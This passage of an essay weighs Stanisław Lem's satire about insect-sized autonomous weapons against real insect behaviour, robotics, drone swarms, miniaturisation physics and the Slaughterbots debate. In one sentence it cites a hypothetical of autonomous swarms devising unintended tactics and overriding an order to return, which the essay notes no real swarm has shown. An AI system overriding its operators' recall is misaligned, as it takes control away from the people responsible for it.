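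If someone moves the cricket a few inches while the wasp is inside inspecting, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects again instead of pulling it in. The engineer Dean Wooldridge wrote in 1963 that this had happened forty times in a row. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the passage famous and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. In *Elbow Room* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the wasp to ask whether people might be sphexish too, only less obviously. If the story is right, what Lem calls "care" is a mechanical routine.

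The philosopher Fred Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its source and found that people had exaggerated it. Jean-Henri Fabre, the French naturalist who devised the test, did report forty repetitions in 1879. But in a second colony of the same species, the wasps he tested caught on after a few attempts and dragged the cricket straight in. An American wasp that George and Elizabeth Peckham tested over several days never needed more than seven repetitions. In 1985 Jane Brockmann published the most systematic trial, with 31 wasps. Twelve repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

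Repeating the visit may also make sense, because some wasps use the burrow to turn round and pull the prey in after them, and parasites can get in while the entrance is open. In the 1930s and 1940s, the Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends and his future wife studied a related species that looks after several burrows at once. They changed the number of caterpillars in a nest and found that a single inspection affected how much food the wasp brought for the rest of that day and even the next, which is very much what Lem meant by care.

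So the wasp is a better example than Hofstadter's readers would think, but a weapons designer would still worry about the twelve that never broke out. Fabre did what an enemy would do. He found a step in the routine that depended on something he could move, and he moved it. Wasps rarely face this kind of interference, but every weapon has people working against it. People fall for tricks too. In 2022 Ukraine put out wooden copies of its rocket launchers, and Ukrainian officials told *The Washington Post* that the decoys had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. But once soldiers have seen through a trick, they can warn one another. Machines with the same built-in routine will all keep falling for it until somebody changes the program.

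### Reflexes in layers

Soon after the mock review came out, two scientists made similar arguments about machines, apparently without having read Lem. In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary carts. One has a light sensor on each side at the front and a motor for each back wheel. Each sensor drives the motor on the opposite side, and more light makes the motor run faster. If a lamp is on the left, the left sensor receives more light, the right wheel turns faster, and the cart swings left and speeds toward the lamp. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side instead, the cart turns away. Braitenberg called the first cart aggressive and the second a coward. An observer who saw only their behaviour would probably assume that the mechanism was far more complicated than two wires connecting sensors to motors.

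Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built real machines on a similar principle from the mid-1980s. A typical robot of the time built a model of the room from its camera images, planned a route and then moved. In 1979, one such robot, the Stanford Cart, took about five hours to travel 20 metres through a room with chairs in it. Brooks replaced the central model with layers of simple behaviour that run at the same time. Each layer has its own connection from sensors to motors, and a higher layer can override part of what a lower one does.

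Suppose a small wheeled robot has three such layers:

1. If anything is within 30 centimetres, turn away from it.
2. Wander about in random directions.
3. When the battery is low, replace the random direction with the direction of the lamp above the charger.

When its battery runs low, the robot heads for the lamp. A chair is in the way, so the first layer turns the robot aside. Once it has rolled clear, the third layer points it at the lamp again, and after a few such turns it is past the chair and on the charger. The robot does this without a map, a plan or anything in its program that stands for a chair, although anyone watching would say that it went round the chair to get home.

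A U-shaped screen in front of the lamp, with its open side towards the robot, would make the robot fail a version of the cricket test. The robot would drive in, turn away from the back wall, head for the lamp and meet the wall again, possibly until its battery was flat. A fourth layer could fix this by making the robot follow the wall for a while after five turns in a minute, but the designer would have to think of the trap first. Brooks conceded that simple behaviours are not guaranteed to add up to a useful one.

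They often did add up. Genghis, a six-legged robot that Brooks's group built in the late 1980s, weighed about a kilogram, climbed over rough ground and followed people. The early Roomba vacuum cleaners, from a company that Brooks co-founded, also worked largely by simple behaviours and cleaned a room without a map. In 2015 the company released a model that made a map, so it no longer had to go over the same floor repeatedly.

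The cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) had expected a limit of this kind in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*. His reply to Brooks opens by asking whether 97% of human activity might need no concepts, a figure close to Lem's. Kirsh agreed that creatures can do a startling amount without reasoning. But he argued that some kinds of perception, learning and control require concepts, and that concepts make other kinds much easier to compute. A Roomba's map is hardly a concept, but it also makes some tasks much easier to compute.

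### Older doesn't mean easier

Lem's billion years is too long, since the first nervous systems are probably no more than about 600 million years old. More importantly, the same history supports the opposite conclusion, which Brooks drew in 1991. Evolution took some three billion years to get from single cells to insects, and only about 450 million more to get to people. If time is a measure of difficulty, most of the difficulty lay in producing the wasp, and reasoning was a fairly simple addition. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had worked on the Stanford Cart, observed in 1988 that computers could do well on intelligence tests and still lack the perception and movement of a one-year-old child.

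Neither inference from evolution is reliable, because the delays may have had little to do with how hard a brain is to design. The engineering record is better evidence, and most of it goes against Lem. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. In March 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered a million dollars for a vehicle that could drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. This was roughly the job Lem had in mind for the wasp, but without traffic. No vehicle got even eight miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the following year.

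DARPA also paid researchers to implant microchips in developing insects so that people could steer the adults. Scientific American's *Visions* explains that the researchers turned to living insects because robots of that complexity were hard to make. Part of the difficulty was finding a light and strong enough power source, which is unrelated to instinct, but there would also be less reason to use living insects if artificial instinct were easy to build.

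### Finding the way home with a few kilobytes

An insect-like skill can take very little computing once someone has worked out how to do it, which strongly supports Lem's argument. Bees, for example, navigate partly by path integration, which means they keep track of the distance and direction of each stretch they fly to work out where home is. After flying 3 metres east and 4 metres north, a bee is 5 metres from home, which lies to the south-west. However, errors add up. If a drone's estimate of its heading is off by 5 degrees, it ends up almost 9 metres to one side after 100 metres. Bees correct for this near the hive by remembering what the surroundings look like.

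Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*, gave a small drone both abilities. The drone first makes a short flight around its starting point and takes pictures in all directions. Path integration supplies the direction and distance home for each picture, and a small neural network learns to estimate them from the picture alone. The drone can then fly far away, come straight back by path integration and let the network guide it over the last stretch. The network doesn't have to be very accurate, because a short step brings the drone closer to home as long as the direction is wrong by less than 90 degrees. In the indoor tests, most errors were below 40 degrees.

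The drone came within half a metre of home on every flight of 30 to 110 metres, using a 3.4-kilobyte network. In windy weather, it did so on 70% of flights of 200 to 600 metres, using a 42-kilobyte network. The best earlier system for a tiny flying robot used 500 kilobytes to navigate an area of 4 by 5 metres. The researchers helped the drone by training most of the networks on a laptop and placing objects on the bare outdoor field as landmarks. In simulated forests, the drone failed mainly by getting stuck near trees that blocked its view, much like the robot behind the screen.

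Other skills are just as compact. *A palm-sized drone can follow walls in complete darkness using artificial whiskers* (2026) describes a 44-gram machine that navigates by touch, with software that needs about 34 kilobytes of extra memory. Fitting everything into an insect-sized body is still a research problem. Zewe (2026), in *This featherweight, flying robot carries its own sensors and computers*, reports that a very light robot at MIT can now carry the electronics it needs to fly without the laboratory's motion-capture system. Lem conflated running an instinct, which can take very little computing, with working out how to program it, which took decades of research for these few kilobytes of software.

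Military drones use similarly narrow control for the last part of an attack. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and a small onboard network picks out the same object in each new frame. If the vehicle drifts left in the picture, the drone turns left, much as Braitenberg's aggressive cart turns toward its lamp. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of successful attacks in Ukraine from 10–20% to 70–80%. This is hard to reconcile with the account of the commander who told RUSI that his pilots did better by hand, unless the guidance helps mostly when jamming cuts the video link and the pilot can't steer.

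### How much a soldier has to understand

Lem is right that fighting takes little intelligence over those last few hundred metres. But by then somebody has already decided that the vehicle is an enemy's, that it isn't a decoy or an ambulance, and that the people beside it aren't surrendering. These decisions take up little of a soldier's day, but the worst mistakes happen in making them.

Lem's argument that intelligence is a hindrance is weaker than it looks. He writes that an "instinct for self-preservation" holds the soldier back, so he is comparing a soldier's instinct with a bee's, and intelligence has little to do with it. A worker bee normally has no offspring, so natural selection can favour a worker that dies for the hive. A machine could be far cleverer than any soldier and still accept its own destruction, provided its design and training hadn't given it a reason to avoid being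 destroyed.

Intelligence can also stop a disaster. In September 1983, the year of the mock review, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The routine for handling an alarm would not have produced that reasoning, which depended on knowing what a war is.

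### The search that Lem called a mistake

Lem's historians laugh at the enthusiasts who programmed computers "to carry on stupid conversations with not-too-bright people". But conversational computers turned out to be a way forward. *Humanity's First Exam*, by the Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), notes that by late 2026 general language models had reached gold-medal standard at the world programming finals and helped with computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids.

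These models can also control bodies. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice runs and was then tested on ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 scenes. It played every melody correctly on a toy piano, and every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

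Real robots are improving quickly as well. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests of two-armed robots on sixteen tasks, with thirty attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Language models now hold the top two places in a ranking of robot controllers, ahead of every system built specially for the purpose, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Brooks had dismissed the idea of using language models to control robots, saying that language had nothing to do with the hard problems of robotics, in a remark quoted in the forum thread *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*

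Speed is still a problem. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested somewhat older models in July and found that they mostly failed at driving a robot's joints directly. Keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 commands a second, and the models could give only one every two and a half to five seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Even with the simulation paused while they computed, no model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. They did much better when they gave general directions to a separate controller that handled the walking. That is close to Brooks's arrangement, with fast reflexes at the bottom and something slower on top.

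Perception is another weak point, and this is a problem for weapons. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers kept only material that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to get all four variants right four times each, the average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

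If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all sixteen answers right only 0.97^16 ≈ 61% of the time. The real figure is much higher because the errors cluster. A model usually handles one group of questions perfectly and keeps failing on another. This is good for most users, but an enemy who finds a group the model fails on can exploit it repeatedly, as Fabre did with his less flexible wasps.

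None of this makes the search for general intelligence a mistake, and Lem's third claim has fared worst. He was right in a narrower sense, because a drone the size of an insect can't carry one of these models, and if jamming cuts its radio link, it has to rely on the small programs on board. But general models have begun to write such programs. Berman and colleagues gave several models four hours and a graphics processor to train controllers for legged robots, and the newer Claude models did better than the older ones. Lem imagined engineers giving up on artificial intelligence and studying insects to create artificial instincts, but a general model may be the quickest way to create them.

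## Swarms of miniature weapons

A soldier that runs on artificial instinct can be very small, because the instinct takes up little room. Lem's historians use the extinction of the dinosaurs to explain why an army would want such small soldiers. About 65 million years ago, a body ten kilometres across hit the Earth and raised enough dust to stop photosynthesis for at least four months. Plants withered and the large animals starved, but at least 700,000 of about 750,000 insect species survived, and the bacteria were unharmed. The impact released at least as much energy as the world's nuclear arsenals would. The historians conclude that the more destructive a force is, the smaller a thing must be to survive it, so an army that expects a nuclear attack should consist of soldiers the size of ants.

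### The lesson of the dinosaurs

Lem's comparison of the asteroid impact with nuclear war is very inaccurate. He gives the asteroid a mass of 3.6 trillion tons. At 20 kilometres a second, a typical speed for such an impact, it would have released energy equal to about 170 million megatons of TNT, roughly ten thousand times the yield of the world's nuclear arsenals in 1983. This should strengthen his case, because insects survived something far worse than a nuclear war.

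Lem gives no source for his species counts, and the fossil record of insects is too patchy to supply them. In 2002 Conrad Labandeira and colleagues reported on insect damage in more than 13,000 fossil plants from North Dakota. Damage by insects that fed on only a few kinds of plant almost disappeared after the impact. A 2013 genetic study of carpenter bees pointed to a mass extinction among them at about the same time, although Lem says bees survived "practically unimpaired".

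Size was also only part of the explanation. Foraminifera are single-celled sea creatures, mostly under a millimetre across, and around nine in ten of the species that lived as plankton died out, while several kinds of crocodile survived. Lem himself blames the deaths on a broken food chain. If he is right, survival depended mostly on how much an animal had to eat and how long it could go without food. Crocodiles can fast for months, and many insects could wait as eggs or pupae. An earlier and even larger extinction, about 252 million years ago, wiped out eight or nine orders of insects, which are groups as broad as the beetles or the flies.

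A species can also survive when nearly all its members die. If each insect has a one-in-a-million chance of living through a catastrophe, a species of ten million will have about ten survivors on average, and the chance that none survives is about e⁻¹⁰, or less than 0.01%. A species of only a thousand, with the same odds for each insect, will almost certainly die out. Small size helps here mainly because small animals can be numerous. Ten insects may be enough to restart a species, but a microarmy works only as a whole, so ten surviving synsects would be useless unless they could build more of themselves.

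An army has to win as well as survive. Insects outlived the dinosaurs without defeating them, and the mammals that took over afterwards grew large. Large weapons can also survive a nuclear strike. In 1983 the safest part of each superpower's arsenal was at sea, in submarines about 170 metres long that the other side couldn't find.

The novel gives a better argument for smallness in one sentence, without relying on a comparison with the catastrophe that killed the dinosaurs. A warhead can't cost much more than its target is worth, so nobody will use one against a weapon the size of a gnat. Defenders face the same problem when a missile costs a hundred times as much as the drone it shoots down.

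### Locusts and self-assembling clouds

The synsects include ceramic crustaceans, titanium worms that burrow into the ground before a nuclear explosion and crawl out afterwards, and flying insects that combine aircraft, pilot and missile. Because nuclear explosions would cut an army's communications, Lem gives his microarmies two ways to fight without a commander.

He calls the first one autonomy. Every unit carries its own programme, and the army moves like a swarm of locusts with no link to headquarters. Any holes shot in the swarm close again. A much larger weapon, the Israeli Harpy, already works on this principle. In Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes it as a small aircraft that can wander over an area for up to six hours and dive on anything that fits its target description, such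 as a certain radar signal. Without a link to headquarters, a weapon has no communications for an enemy to jam, but nobody can call it back or tell it about a ceasefire.

Real locusts depend on one another more than Lem's do. In 2006 Jerome Buhl and colleagues put young locusts into a ring-shaped arena and gradually added more. When there were only a few, the locusts wandered separately, but above roughly 74 per square metre they all marched the same way round. They had no leader, and later experiments suggested that locusts keep moving partly because their neighbours bite the ones that lag behind.

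The second design is telotropism, from the Greek for "goal" and "turning". The parts of a weapon set out separately, approach from many directions and join into a finished machine at the target. Lem's simplest example is an atomic weapon that travels as a cloud of particles as thin as fog, so that a satellite laser has nothing to hit, and becomes a bomb only on arrival. Lem is writing satire and doesn't explain how this would work. In the novel, the enemy can trick such a cloud into assembling too early. Tichy's powder remote is a peaceful version of the same design.

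Real robots have done a little of this. In 2014 Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal at Harvard reported that 1,024 coin-sized robots had arranged themselves into shapes such as a star, using only signals from their neighbours. The robots took about twelve hours on a smooth table, and they stood next to one another without joining.

The two designs also respond differently to losses. If a hundred locust-like weapons set out and 75 arrive, the army keeps three-quarters of its strength. A machine that needs at least 80 of its hundred parts will almost always work if each part has a 90% chance of arriving. If defenders reduce that chance to 75%, it will work only about 15% of the time.

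### Telling friend from foe

Once microarmies have mixed and no front line separates them, they need a way to avoid attacking their own side. Twentieth-century aircraft identified themselves by radio. A ground station sent a coded challenge, and a device on a friendly aircraft sent back the right answer. However, a friendly aircraft could fail to answer. When a Patriot battery shot down a British jet in 2003, the jet's device had probably lost power, according to the British inquiry. Synsects would have further problems, because every reply would reveal the sender's position, and an enemy who captured a synsect could study the code.

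Lem's designers therefore copy the immune system, which can attack germs the body has never met. The body makes immune cells called T cells, with receptors of more or less random shapes, and tests them against its own proteins in the thymus gland. Most of the cells that bind strongly to those proteins die. The survivors circulate and respond to whatever they bind to, which is unlikely to be part of the body.

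In 1994 the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest and three colleagues turned this into a way to detect computer viruses. Their program generates random detectors, throws away any that match the files it has to protect, and raises an alarm if any of the remaining detectors later matches something. Suppose each detector matches one pattern in a hundred. The chance that 500 detectors all miss an intruder is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Generating the detectors is the hard part, because if there are 1,000 patterns to protect, a random detector avoids all of them with probability 0.99^1000, about one in 23,000. The program then has to generate nearly 12 million candidates to keep 500.

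A weapon with such detectors would need neither a password nor a list of enemies. But it would treat everything unfamiliar as foreign, including a cow or a family in a car. The immune system makes this mistake with pollen, and in autoimmune diseases it attacks the body itself. Imitators could also fool the weapon, as Lem realized, since his own synsects pass for gnats, pollen and drops of water. The more basic problem is that an army also has to recognize civilians, a third group with no equivalent in the immune system.

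American plans for swarms have had the same gap. In *Visions of Swarming Robots*, Crogan examined a 2014 presentation by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. In the presentation's animated battles, robots advance through a landscape without villages, farmers or buses on the way to a wedding.

In 2026, people still did most of the work of telling allies from enemies. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, explains that only people can yet recognize a camouflaged ally reliably enough for a battlefield. In *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, Amir (2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose what to bomb by itself but relied on a map that people had drawn. Such a map is useful when the two sides hold separate ground, but Lem's microarmies do not hold separate ground.

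### Three rules for a flock

Lem says little about how a microarmy keeps together. Craig Reynolds, a computer animator, provided much of the answer in 1987, when he wanted to draw flocks of birds without plotting each bird's path. He gave every simulated bird three rules:

1. Separation: steer away from neighbours that are too close.
2. Alignment: match the average speed and direction of the neighbours.
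3. Cohesion: steer towards the average position of the neighbours.

Suppose a bird is flying at 10 metres a second. One neighbour is 2 metres ahead, flying at 12 metres a second, and another is 8 metres ahead, flying at 14. Under the alignment rule, the bird should speed up by 3 metres a second to match its neighbours' average speed. Under the cohesion rule, it should also speed up, to approach their average position 5 metres ahead. If 2 metres is too close, it should slow down under the separation rule. The program gives each rule a weight, adds the results and moves the bird, many times a second. With too little separation the birds collide, and with too little alignment they mill about like gnats. With good weights, the flock turns together and moves round obstacles, although the rules cover only how each bird responds to its neighbours.

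Real starlings behave similarly. Physicists in Rome found in 2008 that each bird responds to its six or seven nearest neighbours, however far away they are. Limiting the number of neighbours also makes the method suitable for large numbers of machines. If each of 10,000 drones tracks seven others, the swarm needs 70,000 links, compared with almost 50 million if every pair had to exchange messages.

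Flocking is harder for drones than for simulated birds because their information arrives late. If drones are flying at 10 metres a second and one learns its neighbour's position half a second late, it reacts to a point 5 metres behind the neighbour. It overcorrects, the next drone does the same, and the flock starts to swing back and forth. In 2018 a Hungarian group led by Gábor Vásárhelyi and Tamás Vicsek got 30 drones to flock outdoors despite such delays, after tuning the rules by simulated evolution. In 2022 ten palm-sized drones from Zhejiang University found their own way through a Chinese bamboo forest.

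Flocking keeps drones together, but they also need a way to share out tasks. *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026) describes a Ukrainian system in which software uses each drone's location, payload and chances of survival to work out which is best placed to continue a mission. If one drone is lost, another can take over its job.

Shared information can also spread mistakes. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone swarms, says in the Future of Life Institute interview that if one drone mistakes a civilian for a soldier and passes the error to 9,999 others, all 10,000 have made the mistake. He adds that a swarm might reach a bad conclusion from many small pieces of information that are each correct. Klare (2024), in *The Killer Robots Are Here. It’s Time to Be Worried*, goes further and imagines swarms that devise tactics nobody intended and perhaps override an order to return. No swarm built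 so far has shown any sign of this. But Reynolds's birds show that a group's behaviour can be hard to predict from the rules its members follow, so an army can learn little about how ten thousand drones will behave by testing one.

### Real swarms and large salvoes

News reports call almost any large group of drones a swarm. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian military website, reserves the word for drones that exchange information, redistribute targets after losses and change their behaviour as a group, and calls drones on preset routes a salvo. By this standard, Russia's raids with hundreds of Shahed drones are not swarms, because there is no public evidence that the drones coordinate in flight. Some of the decoys may relay communications, which would be a step towards swarming.

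In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked bases for long-range bombers with 117 small drones it had hidden deep inside Russia. According to President Zelensky, each drone had its own pilot, so this wasn't a swarm either. Militarnyi credits the result to eighteen months of preparation.

Ukraine uses real swarms, but small ones. With a system from the company Swarmer, an operator sets the mission and the area, and the drones divide scouting and attack among themselves and adjust to losses. A person still confirms the target. Militarnyi mentions groups of three, eight and at most twenty-five drones. Fink and Westlake, who write as developers of such systems, say that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but they don't say how many drones flew on each mission or how much the drones coordinated.

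| Event | Drones | Coordinated among themselves? | Combat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US micro-drone test, 2016 | over 100 | yes | no |
| Intel light show, 2018 | 2,018 | no | no |
| Hungarian flock, 2018 | 30 | yes | no |
| Operation Spiderweb, 2025 | 117 | no | yes |
| Large Shahed raids | hundreds | no public evidence | yes |
| Swarmer's systems in Ukraine | 3 to 25 | partly | yes |
| Auterion tank demonstration, 2026 | 5 | partly | no |

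In the American test mentioned in Scientific American's *Don’t Let Robots Pull the Trigger*, fighter jets released unarmed drones. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article, describes a demonstration by the American company Auterion on a Maryland farm. The operator picked five spots on a picture of an old British tank and pressed a button. Five drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank with chalk bombs.

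Kallenborn, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, cites Intel's light shows as evidence that swarms are easy to enlarge. Intel went from 100 drones in 2016 to 2,018 two years later, and Chinese shows have since passed 10,000. But show drones follow a script in empty sky, with good satellite navigation and no jamming. The shows prove that an operator can launch and track thousands of cheap aircraft, while the largest groups known to have cooperated in combat are about a hundredth of that size.

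Large machines can cooperate too. Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that in November 2026 the US Air Force's new uncrewed jets, controlled by software from the company Shield AI, flew in formation for the first time and practised air combat beyond visual range. The jets are meant to fight beside piloted fighters, and Lem's historians would have considered them obsolete.

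Scharre told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that large swarms will probably be used in war within the next several decades. He thinks the main change will be in command. Armies have squads, platoons and companies because no one can direct 10,000 soldiers individually, and he compares a swarm to a football match with a hundred players a side and fifty balls. Lem's officers lose their jobs for much the same reason, since no one can direct so many weapons individually.

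### What shrinking does to a drone

Lem's weapons go on shrinking until they are as small as dust. On paper, physics is on his side at first. To hover, a drone has to push air downwards hard enough to balance its weight. An ideal rotor needs the power

P = T × √(T / 2ρA)

where T is the thrust, ρ the density of air and A the area that the rotors sweep. The square root is the speed of the air through the rotors. Now make every part of the drone smaller in the same proportion, with L for its length. Weight, and therefore thrust, goes as L³ and rotor area as L², so the air speed goes as √L and the power as L³ × √L = L^3.5. A battery's energy goes with its volume, as L³. Hovering time, energy divided by power, therefore goes as 1/√L, which means that smaller drones stay up longer.

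For example, a 1-kilogram drone with 1,000 square centimetres of rotor area needs at least 62 watts to hover. With a 50-watt-hour battery, it could hover for 48 minutes. A copy one-tenth as long weighs 1 gram and needs 0.02 watts. Its battery holds a thousandth as much energy, but the copy could hover for more than two and a half hours.

Even this ideal drone has no greater range in still air, because its flying speed is also proportional to √L, which cancels the gain in flight time. It does worse in wind. If the large drone can fly at 20 metres a second, the small one can fly at only about 6, so a moderate breeze can hold it in place or carry it off. A gust is thus a destructive force that the larger machine survives better, contrary to the rule Lem drew from the dinosaurs.

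The ideal rotor model also leaves out most of what makes small aircraft difficult. In *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale*, a review of drones under 50 grams, Zango and Lan (2026) explain that air behaves more like syrup at this scale, so friction uses more of the power. Ordinary electric motors also get weaker. *Design of the First Insect-scale Spinning-wing Robot* (2019) calculates that a motor's power is proportional to the fourth power of its length if its speed and its heating per unit of volume stay the same.

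Shrinking such a motor to one-tenth of its length cuts its power per gram to one-tenth. The ideal drone, shrunk by the same factor, still needs about a third of its original power per gram, so a motor that was just strong enough is now too weak by a factor of three. Most builders of insect-sized robots therefore use flapping wings and artificial muscles.

Other parts don't come in the right sizes. *A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control* (2026) reports that the robot's servos, circuit board and battery couldn't shrink in step with its wings. Extra equipment also takes more power to carry. With the same rotors, the power needed rises in proportion to mass to the 3/2, a rule that *Mass Scaling Laws for Energy-Optimal Horizontal Multirotor Flight* (2026) derives for forward flight as well. The Crazyflie, a 27-gram research drone, flies for about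 440 seconds. By this rule, it should fly for about 350 seconds with a 4.4-gram computer and camera board on top. Zango and Lan give the actual figure as about 340.

Sensing was an obstacle until recently. In January 2025, *TinySense* stated that no robot under 10 grams had hovered without outside help to track its position. *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* (Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) reported that the 1.29-gram MIT robot, which carries its own sensors and computer, had done so. It held its position to within a few centimetres during 12-second hovers. In its longest flight, which lasted 30 seconds, a person steered it round some plants with a joystick and landed it on a sunflower.

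The robot can't yet carry its own power supply. Its artificial muscles use 2.04 watts, about 70 times what the ideal rotor above would need for the same weight. The robot can lift 1.9 times its weight, and its builders want lift of 1.3 times the total weight for control, which leaves room for about 0.6 grams of battery. A good battery of that mass would hold 0.12 watt-hours, and the heavier robot would need about 3.6 watts, so it would fly for two minutes at best. The electronics that raise the voltage for the muscles would shorten the flight further.

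| Machine | Mass | Time in the air | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT flapping robot, 2025 | 0.75 g | 1,000 seconds | through a wire |
| MIT and Cornell flapping robot, 2026 | 1.29 g | 30 seconds | external |
| KUBeetle-S flapping robot, 2020 | 15.8 g | 8.8 minutes | battery |
| Crazyflie research drone | 27 g | about 7 minutes | battery |
| Black Hornet military drone | about 33 g | about 30 minutes | battery |
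| First-person-view drone with explosives | over 1 kg | about 15 minutes | battery |

The insect-sized robot with the longest flight time depended on outside cameras as well as a wire. The KUBeetle figure comes from *Towards the Long-Endurance Flight of an Insect-Inspired … Robot* (Phan, Aurecianus and colleagues, 2020), which shows that flapping wings can keep a battery-powered machine up for minutes once it weighs as much as a few coins. The last two times are Choussat's. Lem's dinosaurs died of starvation, but among flying machines the smallest run out of energy first. The useful military drones of 2026 are therefore closer in size to birds than to insects. Better batteries and artificial muscles would allow smaller machines, but a synsect that crosses a battlefield on its own power is still a long way off.

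### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

In November 2017, during UN talks on autonomous weapons, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film it had made with Russell. In the film, a company presents a drone that recognizes faces and carries a small explosive charge. The drones are about the size of a biscuit, much larger than a gnat, but unknown attackers soon use swarms of them to kill politicians and students.

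In the Future of Life Institute interview, Russell explains the film's argument about numbers. Computer scientists call a service scalable if a thousand times as much hardware can do a thousand times as much work. Piloted drones aren't scalable in this sense, because a thousand drones need a thousand pilots. Once each weapon finds its own targets, a few people can launch as many as they can buy. Russell concludes that cheap autonomous weapons are weapons of mass destruction.

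Scharre replied the following month in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He granted that the film worked as propaganda but said it failed as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes his list of the film's assumptions: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can organize large coordinated attacks. He thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful", and said that chicken wire could stop the drones in the film. He did not doubt the technology, and even considered it impossible to keep crude home-made versions out of terrorists' hands.

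In January 2018, Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark answered Scharre point by point. They insisted that the potential for mass destruction follows from autonomy itself, whatever governments intend, and that a treaty could prevent arms companies from producing such weapons in large numbers. Scharre's last response, which CNAS (2018) introduces, attributed the disagreement as much to politics and institutions as to engineering. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) pointed to a then-recent attack with 13 home-made drones on a Russian air base in Syria. He predicted larger and more autonomous attacks, and eventually swarms, but not on a scale that would justify the term "weapons of mass destruction".

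Events since then have supported parts of both positions. Scharre has been right about terrorists so far, since no terrorist group is known to have carried out an attack like those in the film. Governments do produce small lethal drones by the million, but for use against soldiers. Operation Spiderweb showed that small drones can reach well-guarded targets thousands of kilometres away, but a state's intelligence service took a year and a half to prepare it. The operation also needed a pilot for every drone, a limit that Russell expects autonomy to remove, so his point about scale hasn't really been tested.

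Choussat restated the film's thesis in July 2026. He argues that the hardest task for an autonomous drone is telling one person from another on a battlefield, and that an attacker who doesn't care whom he kills doesn't need that ability. He expects the main customers to be rogue states seeking a deterrent. He thinks a swarm would be easier to control than chemical or biological weapons, whereas Kallenborn wants to class armed autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction partly because nobody could fully control them. Choussat's argument about discrimination is good, and it means that slow progress on friend-or-foe recognition offers civilians little protection. His forecast that swarms of thousands or even millions will become generally available, perhaps in 5 to 15 years, is much less certain, because nobody has yet gone from 25 cooperating drones to thousands.

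Defences have also improved a great deal. Jamming was the most important one for most of the war in Ukraine, and Choussat writes that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets. But jamming doesn't work against a drone on a fibre-optic cable, or one that needs no pilot or satellite signal. Chicken wire is now a serious suggestion for stopping drones, and nets cover miles of Ukrainian road. A whole city is harder to cover because people have to go in and out.

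High-power microwaves are the defence best suited to a swarm, because one pulse can burn out the electronics of many drones. In an August 2025 demonstration, the American company Epirus disabled 49 drones with a single pulse. Lem's cloud would lose its main advantage against such a weapon, since the defender would no longer have to hit the insects one at a time. But buildings block much of the energy, so the defender has to hit the drones before they spread out among the streets.

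## Machines that design weapons and advise governments

In the mock review, people design and build the microarmies' first synsects. Later, "construction battalions" of microscopic machines design new ones, test them in combat and send them into mass production. Lem attributes the change to "sociointegrative degeneration", a pompous name for each soldier getting simpler and more disposable while the army as a whole gets too complicated for anyone to understand.

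Lem compares such an army to a community of plants and animals that compete with and depend on one another. An officer could know everything about each kind of synsect and still have no idea what would happen if he removed one. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of kinds. Ten kinds of machine form 45 pairs, and 400 kinds form 79,800.

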